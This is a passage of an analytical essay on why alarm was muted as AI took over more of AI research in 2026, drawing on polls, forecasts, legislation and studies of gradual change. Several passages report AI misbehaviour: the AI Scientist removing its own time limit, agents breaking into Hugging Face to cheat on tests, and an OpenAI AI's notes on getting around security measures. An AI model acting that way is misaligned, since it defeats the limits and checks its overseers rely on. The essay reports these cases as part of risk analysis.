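Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training and expected progress to "still seem fast".

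Several other AI executives joined the call that weekend, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wanted more. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), she noted Amodei's admission that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

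Two academics quoted by the Associated Press drew opposite conclusions from AI's growing part in research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said people had used each generation of models to help write the code for the next "for years", which made the change seem familiar. He also thought that past attempts to have AI train better AI had brought only minor improvements, another reason for calm. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in 2023, was alarmed by the overall trend rather than by any single advance. He pointed to Anthropic's charts of AI doing more and more of the research, and thought full autonomy was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

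### What the public thought

Polls that autumn found the public worried about AI. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

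These results strongly suggest that the public felt some alarm in 2026. They are much weaker evidence of alarm about self-improvement, because the main findings concern speed, safety, human control and jobs. A person may want AI to slow down without knowing that it helps to build its successors. About 8 in 10 people in the Associated Press poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

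The polls also cannot show that the summer's events caused the concern, because a majority already favoured caution well before coding agents worked. In the summer of 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of American voters supported slowing AI development. The questions differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Public concern also did not move President Donald Trump. Ortutay and Sanders report that he had pushed back against a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, and that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

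### November: a number changes the forecasts

On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Forecasters who had studied AI research for years changed their predictions within days. Cotra, who had called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot in August, thought METR's report was "much bigger" and the most important news about the risks of AI in a couple of years.

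The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then runs out of control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Its members also revised their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. METR's report was the biggest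 of several reasons for the change.

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3. If he and the AI Futures Project meant the same thing by "speed-up", AI was adding between two and five times as much extra speed as he had expected. Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of automated AI research at the group Forethought, was also surprised. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that full automation now looked closer and that AI was moving towards it faster. He was less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, because that depends on whether the loop can keep accelerating without more computing power.

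Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's report and wondered why others were. People inside the laboratories had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up, and he thought anybody who needed the report to believe them had made an earlier mistake. He is right that the warnings were public, but his judgment is a little harsh. METR's first trial had shown how unreliable such impressions can be, so an outside measurement deserved more weight than another report from insiders.

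The forecasters were reacting to METR's measurement of a faster pace that had begun about a year earlier, even though they had followed AI throughout. They resemble Ball's bystander after somebody hands him a speed gun and the reading shocks him, although the car had been accelerating for some time.

### Fourteen days, and the bills in Congress

Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would begin with an experiment. After training a model more capable than any before it, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

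The promise restricted the loop itself, unlike any of the preparations listed under Anthropic's scaling policy, but the restriction was small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He imagined that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks. The AI Futures Project responded more politely but wanted far more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

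The summer's incidents prompted the first proposal in Congress for a ban. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026) reported on 3 September that Sanders and Casar were responding to "a rash of incidents". Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Later that month they set out a bill to outlaw superintelligence. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders wanted it to be an issue in the midterm elections, and told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

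In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). He was well placed to press for it. Democrats had won the House, and *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he would again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which had more than 100 members, and meet weekly with the incoming Speaker.

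Researchers and companies had left open what counts as self-improvement, so legislators would have to define it in any such ban, and the ban's effect would depend on their definition. A law covering any AI that helps build better AI would forbid much of the ordinary work of every leading laboratory, while one covering only systems that design their successors without people would forbid nothing that Anthropic says it is doing.

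Three other major proposals would regulate the most advanced AI without banning self-improvement. None had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the pace of AI research, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the speed-up at Anthropic grew by 5% a month from METR's estimate of 1.9, it would reach about 4.6 in that time.

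## Whether slow change dulls alarm

The gradualness explanation depends on Premise 3, that people react more to the size of a step than to the level it reaches. Psychologists, economists and climate researchers have tested versions of this idea, mostly with weather, pictures and money.

### The boiling frog

In the popular story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, while a frog in cool water that is heated slowly stays until it dies. The story has a basis in real experiments. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water while looking for the location of the soul. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed put, but an intact one tried to escape when the water reached 25°C.

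Two later experimenters heated the water much more slowly and reported the opposite. In one of Carl Fratscher's trials, the water took 2 hours and 16 minutes to go from 20°C to 38°C, and the frog stayed in it until it stopped breathing. In another, Fratscher warmed the water gently to about 25°C and then turned up the flame. The frog became agitated and tried to get out before the water reached 30°C, well below the temperature the first frog had put up with. Taken alone, these two trials illustrate Premise 3.

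| Experiment | Heating per minute | What intact frogs did |
|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | 3.8°C | Tried to escape at 25°C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | under 0.2°C | Reportedly did not try to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875 | about 0.13°C | Stayed until breathing stopped |
| São Paulo, 2018 | 0.17°C to 0.87°C | All 15 left |

Modern biologists reject both halves of the story. A frog dropped into boiling water dies, and when the water warms by about 1°C a minute, according to Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, the frog becomes more and more active and eventually jumps out if it can. The São Paulo researchers used bullfrogs in a dry container. The frogs left at an average body temperature of 35.9°C regardless of how fast they were heated, so they were responding to the temperature itself. Of another 15 frogs that were severely dehydrated, eight stayed and died. In a study of gardener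 ants, the insects left at lower temperatures when the heating was slower.

Neither modern test of frogs was quite as slow as Fratscher's, so his result could still hold for extremely slow heating, but the popular story claims much more than that. In any case, finding out whether people respond to the level or to the rate of change requires studying people.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" to describe how a profession can lose track of a slow change. Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures losses from there. If stocks fall from 100 to 50 during one generation's careers and from 50 to 25 during the next, each generation reports that half the fish have gone, and nobody reports the total loss of three-quarters.

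In Pauly's version, the old baseline disappears when the people who remember it retire, so nobody has to get used to the change. That process is too slow to explain the calm about AI coding, since most people who tried Copilot in 2021 were presumably still working five years later and could remember writing code by hand.

Baselines can also shift within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) found this in what Americans wrote about the weather. The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million Twitter users from March 2014 to November 2016, and counted those containing words about weather for each county and week. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1981 to 1990 average for the same place and time of year.

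Some counties had warmed or cooled since the 1980s and others had hardly changed, so the same departure from the old average was new in some places and familiar in others. In cold weather, people at first posted more about unusual cold, but they stopped remarking on it after about five straight years. In hot, humid weather, comments on unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

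From these results Moore and colleagues worked out what people were treating as normal. Their baseline for year y is a weighted average of the temperatures between two and eight years earlier:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

The weights add up to one, and the years from two to four years back count most. The weather feels unusual to the extent that T(y) differs from B(y). If the climate warms steadily by r degrees a year and the baseline is on average L years old, the difference is always

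T(y) − B(y) = r × L

If, for illustration, the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people's sense of normal lags four years behind, the weather seems 0.2°C too warm after ten years of warming and still only 0.2°C too warm after eighty, when the true rise is 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the 21st-century climate under high emissions. On average, 26% of years were cooler than people would by then expect.

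People still disliked the unusual temperatures they had stopped posting about. The researchers tested this by scoring the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made the language more negative, and this effect had not faded after five to ten years.

This is the best evidence that large numbers of people, in daily life, judge a slow change against the recent past. It supports Premise 2, that people compared each step with the one before. It is weaker evidence about alarm, since people can worry about the climate without posting about warm weather. Moore and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two. They found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual recent weather was by the shifting baseline, even after they allowed for the total warming since the 1980s, but they thought this needed more work. They also suspected that storms, floods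 and wildfires are harder to get used to than changes in average temperature. The Hugging Face attack was more like one of those disasters than a change in average temperature, and it did change people's minds.

### A lake that freezes or does not

If slow trends fail to worry people because no step stands out, a record with steps that do should worry them more. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 799 people. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the researchers generated the two sets of data with matching correlations, so the trend was equally strong in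 both.

Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for people who saw the lake record and 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. In a version with data from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more, even though they had seen no temperature data.

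Across the experiments, the effect was d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

The researchers suspected that yes-or-no records create an illusion of a sudden shift. A lake might go steadily from freezing in nine winters out of ten to freezing in one out of ten. Somebody looking at the record sees mostly frozen winters, then mostly open water, and concludes that the change happened in a particular year. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of those who were shown the lake record thought there was a turning point, compared with 56% of those who were shown the temperatures. In both groups, people who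 thought there was a turning point rated the impact higher.

But the people who saw the smooth curve still gave an average of 6.6 out of 10, so they were not indifferent to a gradual trend. They also saw all eighty years at once. The experiment tested ways to display a slow change, so it cannot show how people respond when they live through one.

A striking display can also mislead. *Know Your Stripes?* tested climate stripes, a popular graphic showing each year's temperature as a coloured bar. The stripes did not make people's knowledge of past or predicted temperatures more accurate, and first-time viewers overestimated temperatures by even more. Participants generally put past temperatures well above the historical record and future temperatures well above the worst official projection. They had lived through decades of slow warming and overestimated it, which is evidence against the view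 that slow change always goes unnoticed.

### Objects that fade from a photograph

People can miss a gradual change even while they are looking for it. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000), participants watched photographs in which one object, such as a chimney on a house, faded in or out over 12 seconds. They knew that something would appear or disappear, and afterwards they clicked where they thought it had happened.

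The researchers compared this with two other ways of showing the same changes. In one, a grey screen covered the picture for a quarter of a second before the altered picture appeared. In the other, which they tried on a separate group of nine people, the altered picture immediately replaced the original.

| How the object appeared or vanished | Changes found |
|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% |
| Over 12 seconds | 64.3% |
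| Behind a brief grey screen | 57.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance, but the top row is clearly different. Simons and colleagues concluded that a sudden change produces a signal that draws attention to it, while a slow one can go unnoticed even though anyone looking at the right spot could see it.

People who see the grey screen are like the legislator who looked at AI coding in 2022 and not again until 2026, and who would be expected to notice more than a daily user. In the experiment with objects, people found no more changes with the interruption than without it. They did find more with it in the other experiment, as did participants in a later study of faces. Only 15% of observers in that study noticed a facial expression changing gradually during a single viewing, about a third of the rate with an interruption.

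Some programmers describe changes in their work that they didn't notice as they happened. Adam Tornhill, for example, describes not realising that he had stopped writing code by hand. He had noticed the arrival of agents, though, and missed only the change in his own habits. Failing to notice a gradual change explains why someone isn't alarmed by it, but not why people who have noticed it stay calm.

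### Misconduct and subsidies that grow by degrees

A study of cheating seems to come closer to alarm, because its participants had to decide whether to object. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned more for approving higher estimates, but faced a $5 penalty if a random check caught them approving a bad one.

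The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. Over the final six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group approved 24%. In a second study with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12%.

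This would strongly support Premise 3 if it were reliable. But Max Bazerman, one of the two researchers, wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". Writing on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Francesca Gino's joint papers, he said he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies and that it did not confirm the original result. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Fortune (2023) reported that a journal withdrew two of Gino's other papers in 2023 after a blog challenged their data. Gino has denied any wrongdoing, according to The Atlantic (2025).

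Writers on AI should therefore stop citing the penny jar as proof that people accept anything if it comes gradually. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a separate experiment by Welsh and colleagues, in which 73 students earned money for solving maths problems and the reward rose either gradually or all at once. That experiment concerned people's own cheating, not whether they object to what others do.

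The economists Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, tested the frog story more directly. People in their experiment could contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone in the group whoever pays for it, and a subsidy that rose either quickly or very slowly made contributing cheaper. When the subsidy rose to a middling level, people contributed somewhat more, and the speed made little difference. When it rose to a high level, contributions increased strongly if the rise was quick but only modestly if it was slow.

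Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing Premise 3. The subsidy reached the same level by two routes, and people did less in response when it rose slowly. But the subsidy was a welcome change in a laboratory game, and a weak response to an opportunity doesn't necessarily mean people would respond weakly to a danger.

### Slow changes that did cause alarm

Gradual change can also make people quicker to see a threat. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and his colleagues published experiments in which participants judged one item after another. When threatening faces became rare, people began to call neutral faces threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones. People also began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it.

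As threats became rarer, these participants lowered their standard for what counted as a threat. If slow change simply dulled people, they should have relaxed. The finding is less of a problem for Premise 2, because the participants were also judging each case against others they had recently seen. Impressive feats of AI coding became more common between 2021 and 2026, so a similar effect might have raised the standard for an impressive feat and made each new one seem more ordinary.

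Atmospheric carbon dioxide is a better counterexample. Charles David Keeling began measuring it on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in 1958, when the level was around 315 parts per million. At first it rose by less than one part per million a year, which was less than the seasonal swing caused by plants growing and decaying. Nobody could feel the rise, and no year stood out. Yet by 1965 scientific advisers to President Lyndon Johnson were using Keeling's figures to warn about the climate.

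The people who watched the curve most closely were among the first to worry about it, though if gradual change dulls alarm, they should have grown used to it. They kept measuring the same quantity in the same way from a fixed starting point, so each new reading showed the whole rise since 1958 as well as the latest small increase.

Wider concern took much longer. *Coverage of climate change in introductory biology textbooks, 1970–2019* found few graphs on the subject before the 1990s, although almost every textbook published after 1988 had a figure combining carbon dioxide with global temperature. For decades, measurement alone did not alarm the public, but it meant the evidence was already plotted as a line on a chart when people came to look.

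### What carries over to AI coding

Speed is the biggest difference. Moore and colleagues found that people took about five years to get used to unusual temperatures, and AI coding went from completing lines to working overnight in about the same time. Suppose that AI's time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023. If a person's idea of normal is L months old, current models can handle tasks

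2^(L/4)

times as long as that person expects.

| Age of the person's idea of normal | How much longer the tasks now are |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times |

People judge weather against a baseline whose most recent part is two years old. If they had judged AI against a baseline that old, they would have been constantly astonished. So if gradual change kept them calm, they must have updated their expectations within months.

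Heavy users might adjust quickly enough if the number of encounters with a change matters more than the time between them. A county has only one last week of March each year, so five years of unusual weather in that week amounts to about five encounters. A programmer who tries every important release could have five encounters with better AI in little more than a year. But this reasoning is a guess, and Jozefiak still had three shocks in a year despite constant use.

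The early users were also experts, unlike most participants in these studies. Expertise might have helped them notice the change, since they had old projects and test scores to compare against. But expertise did not help the developers in METR's first trial judge their own speed. An expert may also be calm after considering what AI can now do and deciding that it is safe, a possibility that none of the experiments on photographs or penny jars allows for.

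People outside the laboratories could not see each increase in AI's share of the code, so the evidence about getting used to gradual change hardly applies to them in that case. METR's time horizons were public and are the closest equivalent to Keeling's curve. The people who followed that chart grew more worried as it rose, much as the climate scientists had.

The finding about lakes best fits the years 2021 to 2026. An agent either finishes a job or does not, which may be why programmers reported a jump in the winter of 2025–26 even though METR's curve showed no clear break. Other strong reactions also followed yes-or-no questions, such as whether agents had broken into a real company or whether improvement at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. A month-to-month rise in the share of code written by AI did not settle any question of that kind.

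Alarm may therefore depend less on how gradual a change is than on whether it crosses a line people can see. The small size of the effect is a reason for caution, however. In the experiment, replacing a curve with a yes-or-no record moved opinions by about one point out of ten, far less than the difference between calm and alarm.

### Testing the claim on AI itself

A direct test would bring two groups to the same knowledge of AI in 2026 by different routes. It could work like this:

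1. Recruit people who have barely followed AI and assign them to the groups at random.
2. Each week for twelve weeks, give the gradual group a short account of one stage, starting with Copilot in 2021 and ending with agents that work overnight.
3. Give the sudden group articles on unrelated technology for eleven weeks. In the twelfth, give them a page on AI coding in 2021 and the same final account that the gradual group reads.
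4. Test everyone on the facts about 2026, so that a difference in knowledge does not pass for a difference in alarm.
5. Ask how worried they are and how worried they think other people are. Then offer them the chance to sign a petition, or to give part of their payment to a group that wants to slow AI down.

The question about other people tests for common knowledge. The petition and the payment are included because people can say they are worried without giving anything up.

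The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For the usual standards (an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% risk of a false one), each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people. An effect as large as the one in the lake experiment, d = 0.40, would take 100 in each group. Half that effect would take 400.

If the sudden group were clearly more worried and more willing to act, that would be good support for Premise 3. If both groups were equally calm, that would suggest that people had looked at the level AI had reached and did not find it frightening. If both were equally alarmed, the pace of the news would not explain the public's calm, and a lack of information would become a more likely reason.

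Twelve weeks of reading is a poor substitute for five years of work, so it would help to study programmers too. Some employers banned AI tools for legal or security reasons. If one of them lifted its ban in 2026, its programmers would go from writing code by hand to supervising agents almost overnight, and the delay would not have been their choice. Researchers could survey them a month later, along with programmers doing similar work at firms that had allowed every release since Copilot. If gradual change dulls alarm, the newcomers should be much more frightened.

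## Other explanations for the missing alarm

Until somebody runs such a study, we have to rely on the events of 2021 to 2026 as evidence. At least six other explanations for the calm do not depend on small steps, and they lead to different predictions about who should have worried and when.

### People still choose the goals

Perhaps people stayed calm because nothing alarming had happened. People still decided what to build and whether the AI's code worked. In the same essay that gave the 80% figure, Anthropic reported "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

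Zitong Yang defended a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Der Spiegel that June. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Yang gives two reasons for thinking that self-improvement still depends on people. The first is that people still decide which part of the code today's models should improve, whereas a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. The second is that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If it can't tell a good change from a bad one, the loop may stop after a single turn.

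Salvaggio makes a similar point by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. A self-improvement loop needs a signal that shows which changes to keep. In coding and mathematics, a program can supply that signal by checking the answer, and training on checkable answers explains much of the recent progress there. He argues that models cannot yet produce an equally good signal for the rest of research. As evidence, he describes an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and interpret the results, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

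If people were calm because humans were still in charge, the pace of change didn't matter. Somebody who learned everything about 2026 in one afternoon would be as calm as somebody who had followed every release, as long as both knew this. Those who knew most about the remaining human role should also have been the calmest. But employees of the AI companies organised the July statement, and professional forecasters reacted most strongly to METR's assessment, which counts against this explanation. Still, they could agree with Yang about the present and worry about how long it would last.

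Anthropic also explains how people could be overtaken while still making the most important decisions. Big ideas are rare, and most progress between them is incremental work, which Claude does well. If people only set the direction, each can steer far more work, so research speeds up even if Claude's judgement never improves.

The case for calm was stronger early in 2026 than late. Before METR's assessment, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times but the speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. By November, METR's figure for Anthropic was 1.9, most of it probably due to AI. Full autonomy is also a poor threshold for deciding when to worry. Good argued that the start of self-improvement might be the last good time to intervene, so people who wait for full autonomy may react too late.

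### Understanding makes AI seem dull

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander offered a bleaker explanation in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. He wrote that in 2010 it was easy to list what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators neither programmed nor wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, he argued, AI had done all of these, and each time the explanation was boring.

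One of his examples is the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI. Its operators gave it a computer program, and it proposed improvements, tested them with a coding tool called Aider and wrote up the results as a scientific paper. The operators also set a time limit, and when the system ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the limit.

Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had examined the case in depth, was not impressed. Aider works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. Here the error was that time had run out, so the model removed the time limit. The system's programmers had not tried to stop it from changing its own code.

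Alexander largely accepted this account, which bothered him. He thought that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", rather than that people would see AI do something scary and then ignore it. Any single advance looks like a mere trick once somebody explains it, although the whole series of dismissals looks more like raising the standard each time AI meets it. He could not rule out a future in which everybody knows that AIs try to escape from their computers and regards this as a job for the security department.

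If Alexander is right, a sudden feat should seem as dull as a gradual one once people know how it works, and those who understand it best should be the least frightened. The GPT-5.3-Codex statement fits this well. Headlines that the model had built itself gave way to the explanation that it had debugged training runs and analysed logs, which sounds like routine software work.

Understanding an event makes it duller only if the details turn out to be less serious than the headline. A closer look at the AI Scientist's apparent escape showed that it was an error message. The Hugging Face attack was very nearly the event that Alexander had imagined people shrugging off. It frightened many of those who studied it, even though it had a boring explanation, which was that the agents were only trying to cheat on their tests. Investigators had expected to find a few agents and found about 1,200.

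A July 2026 report is harder to classify. Schlak writes that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI employees had found notes in which an in-house AI described how its future versions could get around internal security measures. This may have an ordinary explanation too, because coding agents often leave notes for later sessions. But Schlak thought events at OpenAI raised questions that frightened even some technology enthusiasts.

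### Nobody wants to react first

In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes they let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. *Bystander Apathy* gives the results:

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One person | 75% |
| Three people who knew nothing about the experiment | 38% |
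| One person and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

The groups were small (38% is three groups out of eight), but the differences are large. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, whatever the others did, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

To bring this down to 38%, each person's chance must fall to about 15%. So being with others made people roughly a fifth as likely to act as they were alone.

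Psychologists usually give two reasons. Each person hopes that somebody else will step forward and risk being wrong. Each also sees that the others look calm and concludes that nothing is the matter, without realising that the others are doing the same. An engineer who noticed in 2025 that AI was writing most of her code would have seen her colleagues carrying on as usual.

If the bystander explanation is right, people should be more worried in private than they appear in public, and once a few respected people speak up, others should quickly follow. If people had simply got used to the change, they wouldn't be hiding any worry. Events in the second half of 2026 offer some support for the bystander explanation. Polls found widespread concern, and several executives joined Amodei's call for a slowdown within a weekend. John Schulman signed the employees' statement because it would help create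 common knowledge.

But the statement gained only 37 more signatures after publication, though the organisers may have stopped looking for them. The experiment also doesn't account for people who openly raise the alarm, as Yudkowsky had for two decades and the Future of Life Institute did in 2023, when it publicly called for a pause. AI companies had another reason not to go first. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, even if everyone knows that everyone is worried, and breaking the silence in July did not change that.

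### The evidence stayed inside the companies

People cannot be alarmed by something they don't know about. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that argument relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not examine, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In November, METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

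Outsiders could not try the best models either, and the faster progress at Anthropic was clear only with those models included. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that companies also use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as the public does. Even an outsider who carefully tested every release could therefore have had a badly outdated idea of what AI was doing inside these companies.

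If secrecy kept people calm, insiders would have been more worried than outsiders, and outsiders would have become worried when companies disclosed developments rather than when they happened. The gradualness explanation predicts that insiders would have been less worried than outsiders, because they saw every small step and had the best chance to get used to the change. The evidence on this point clearly favours the secrecy explanation. Employees raised the alarm in July, and forecasters revised their predictions in November because of a change in pace that had begun a year earlier.

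Yet companies also made startling plans and figures public. Ball noted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that OpenAI was openly planning to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. The figures Anthropic did release were alarming when extrapolated. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated from the company's figures on how much of its research Claude led, and concluded that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and that full automation was plausibly close by the end of that year.

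Full disclosure might not have produced a moment of alarm, because people who saw all the evidence would probably still have argued about what it meant. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

### The warnings came from companies with something to sell

Most of what the public heard about AI building AI came from businesses that needed investors. Scientific American called Anthropic's June warning "politically fraught" because the company wanted a way to slow a race in which it was a front-runner. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest huge first-round investments were going to start-ups focused on self-improvement. One of these, Recursive Superintelligence, raised more than $650 million within a few months, according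 to Schlak. Its co-founder Jeff Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI within five years at 50%, which may be his honest opinion but is also the outcome his investors are betting on.

A reader who distrusts such statements need not be in denial. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if it is true) / (chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up research. Suppose also that a company would have a 90% chance of announcing this if it were true, and a 60% chance if it were false, because the claim attracts money. The company's announcement should then raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. If an outside evaluator had the same 90% chance of reporting a real speedup but only a 10% chance of reporting a false one, its report should raise the estimate from 20% to 69%.

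On this account, people respond to the source of the news rather than the size of the step. They should react more to a claim from somebody with nothing to sell, and should also believe a company that admits something embarrassing. Both happened in 2026. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that its models had broken into another company, and the disclosure alarmed people more than any of its announcements about faster research. Staff at Anthropic had talked about the speed-up for months before METR measured it, but it was METR's report that changed the forecasts. METR also supplied a method and a range of uncertainty, so its independence may not have been the only reason.

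METR also drew suspicion. Salvaggio described its assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, mentioned METR's close ties to the industry, and noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment for the work, but a sceptical reader could reasonably have wanted an evaluator more independent of the company.

Distrust best explains the lack of alarm at statements about research inside the laboratories, which hardly anyone else could check. It cannot explain why programmers were calm, because they used the tools and could see for themselves what AI could do. Investors also took the claims seriously when they sold software shares that February.

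### More code, but not much more software

Most people do not read code, and they may have stayed calm because little changed in the software they use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users. The study covered more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer who had been active exactly a year earlier, because programmers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

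The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. The last column adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool.

| What the researchers counted | Code completion | Agents working beside the programmer | Agents working alone | Total compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
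| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

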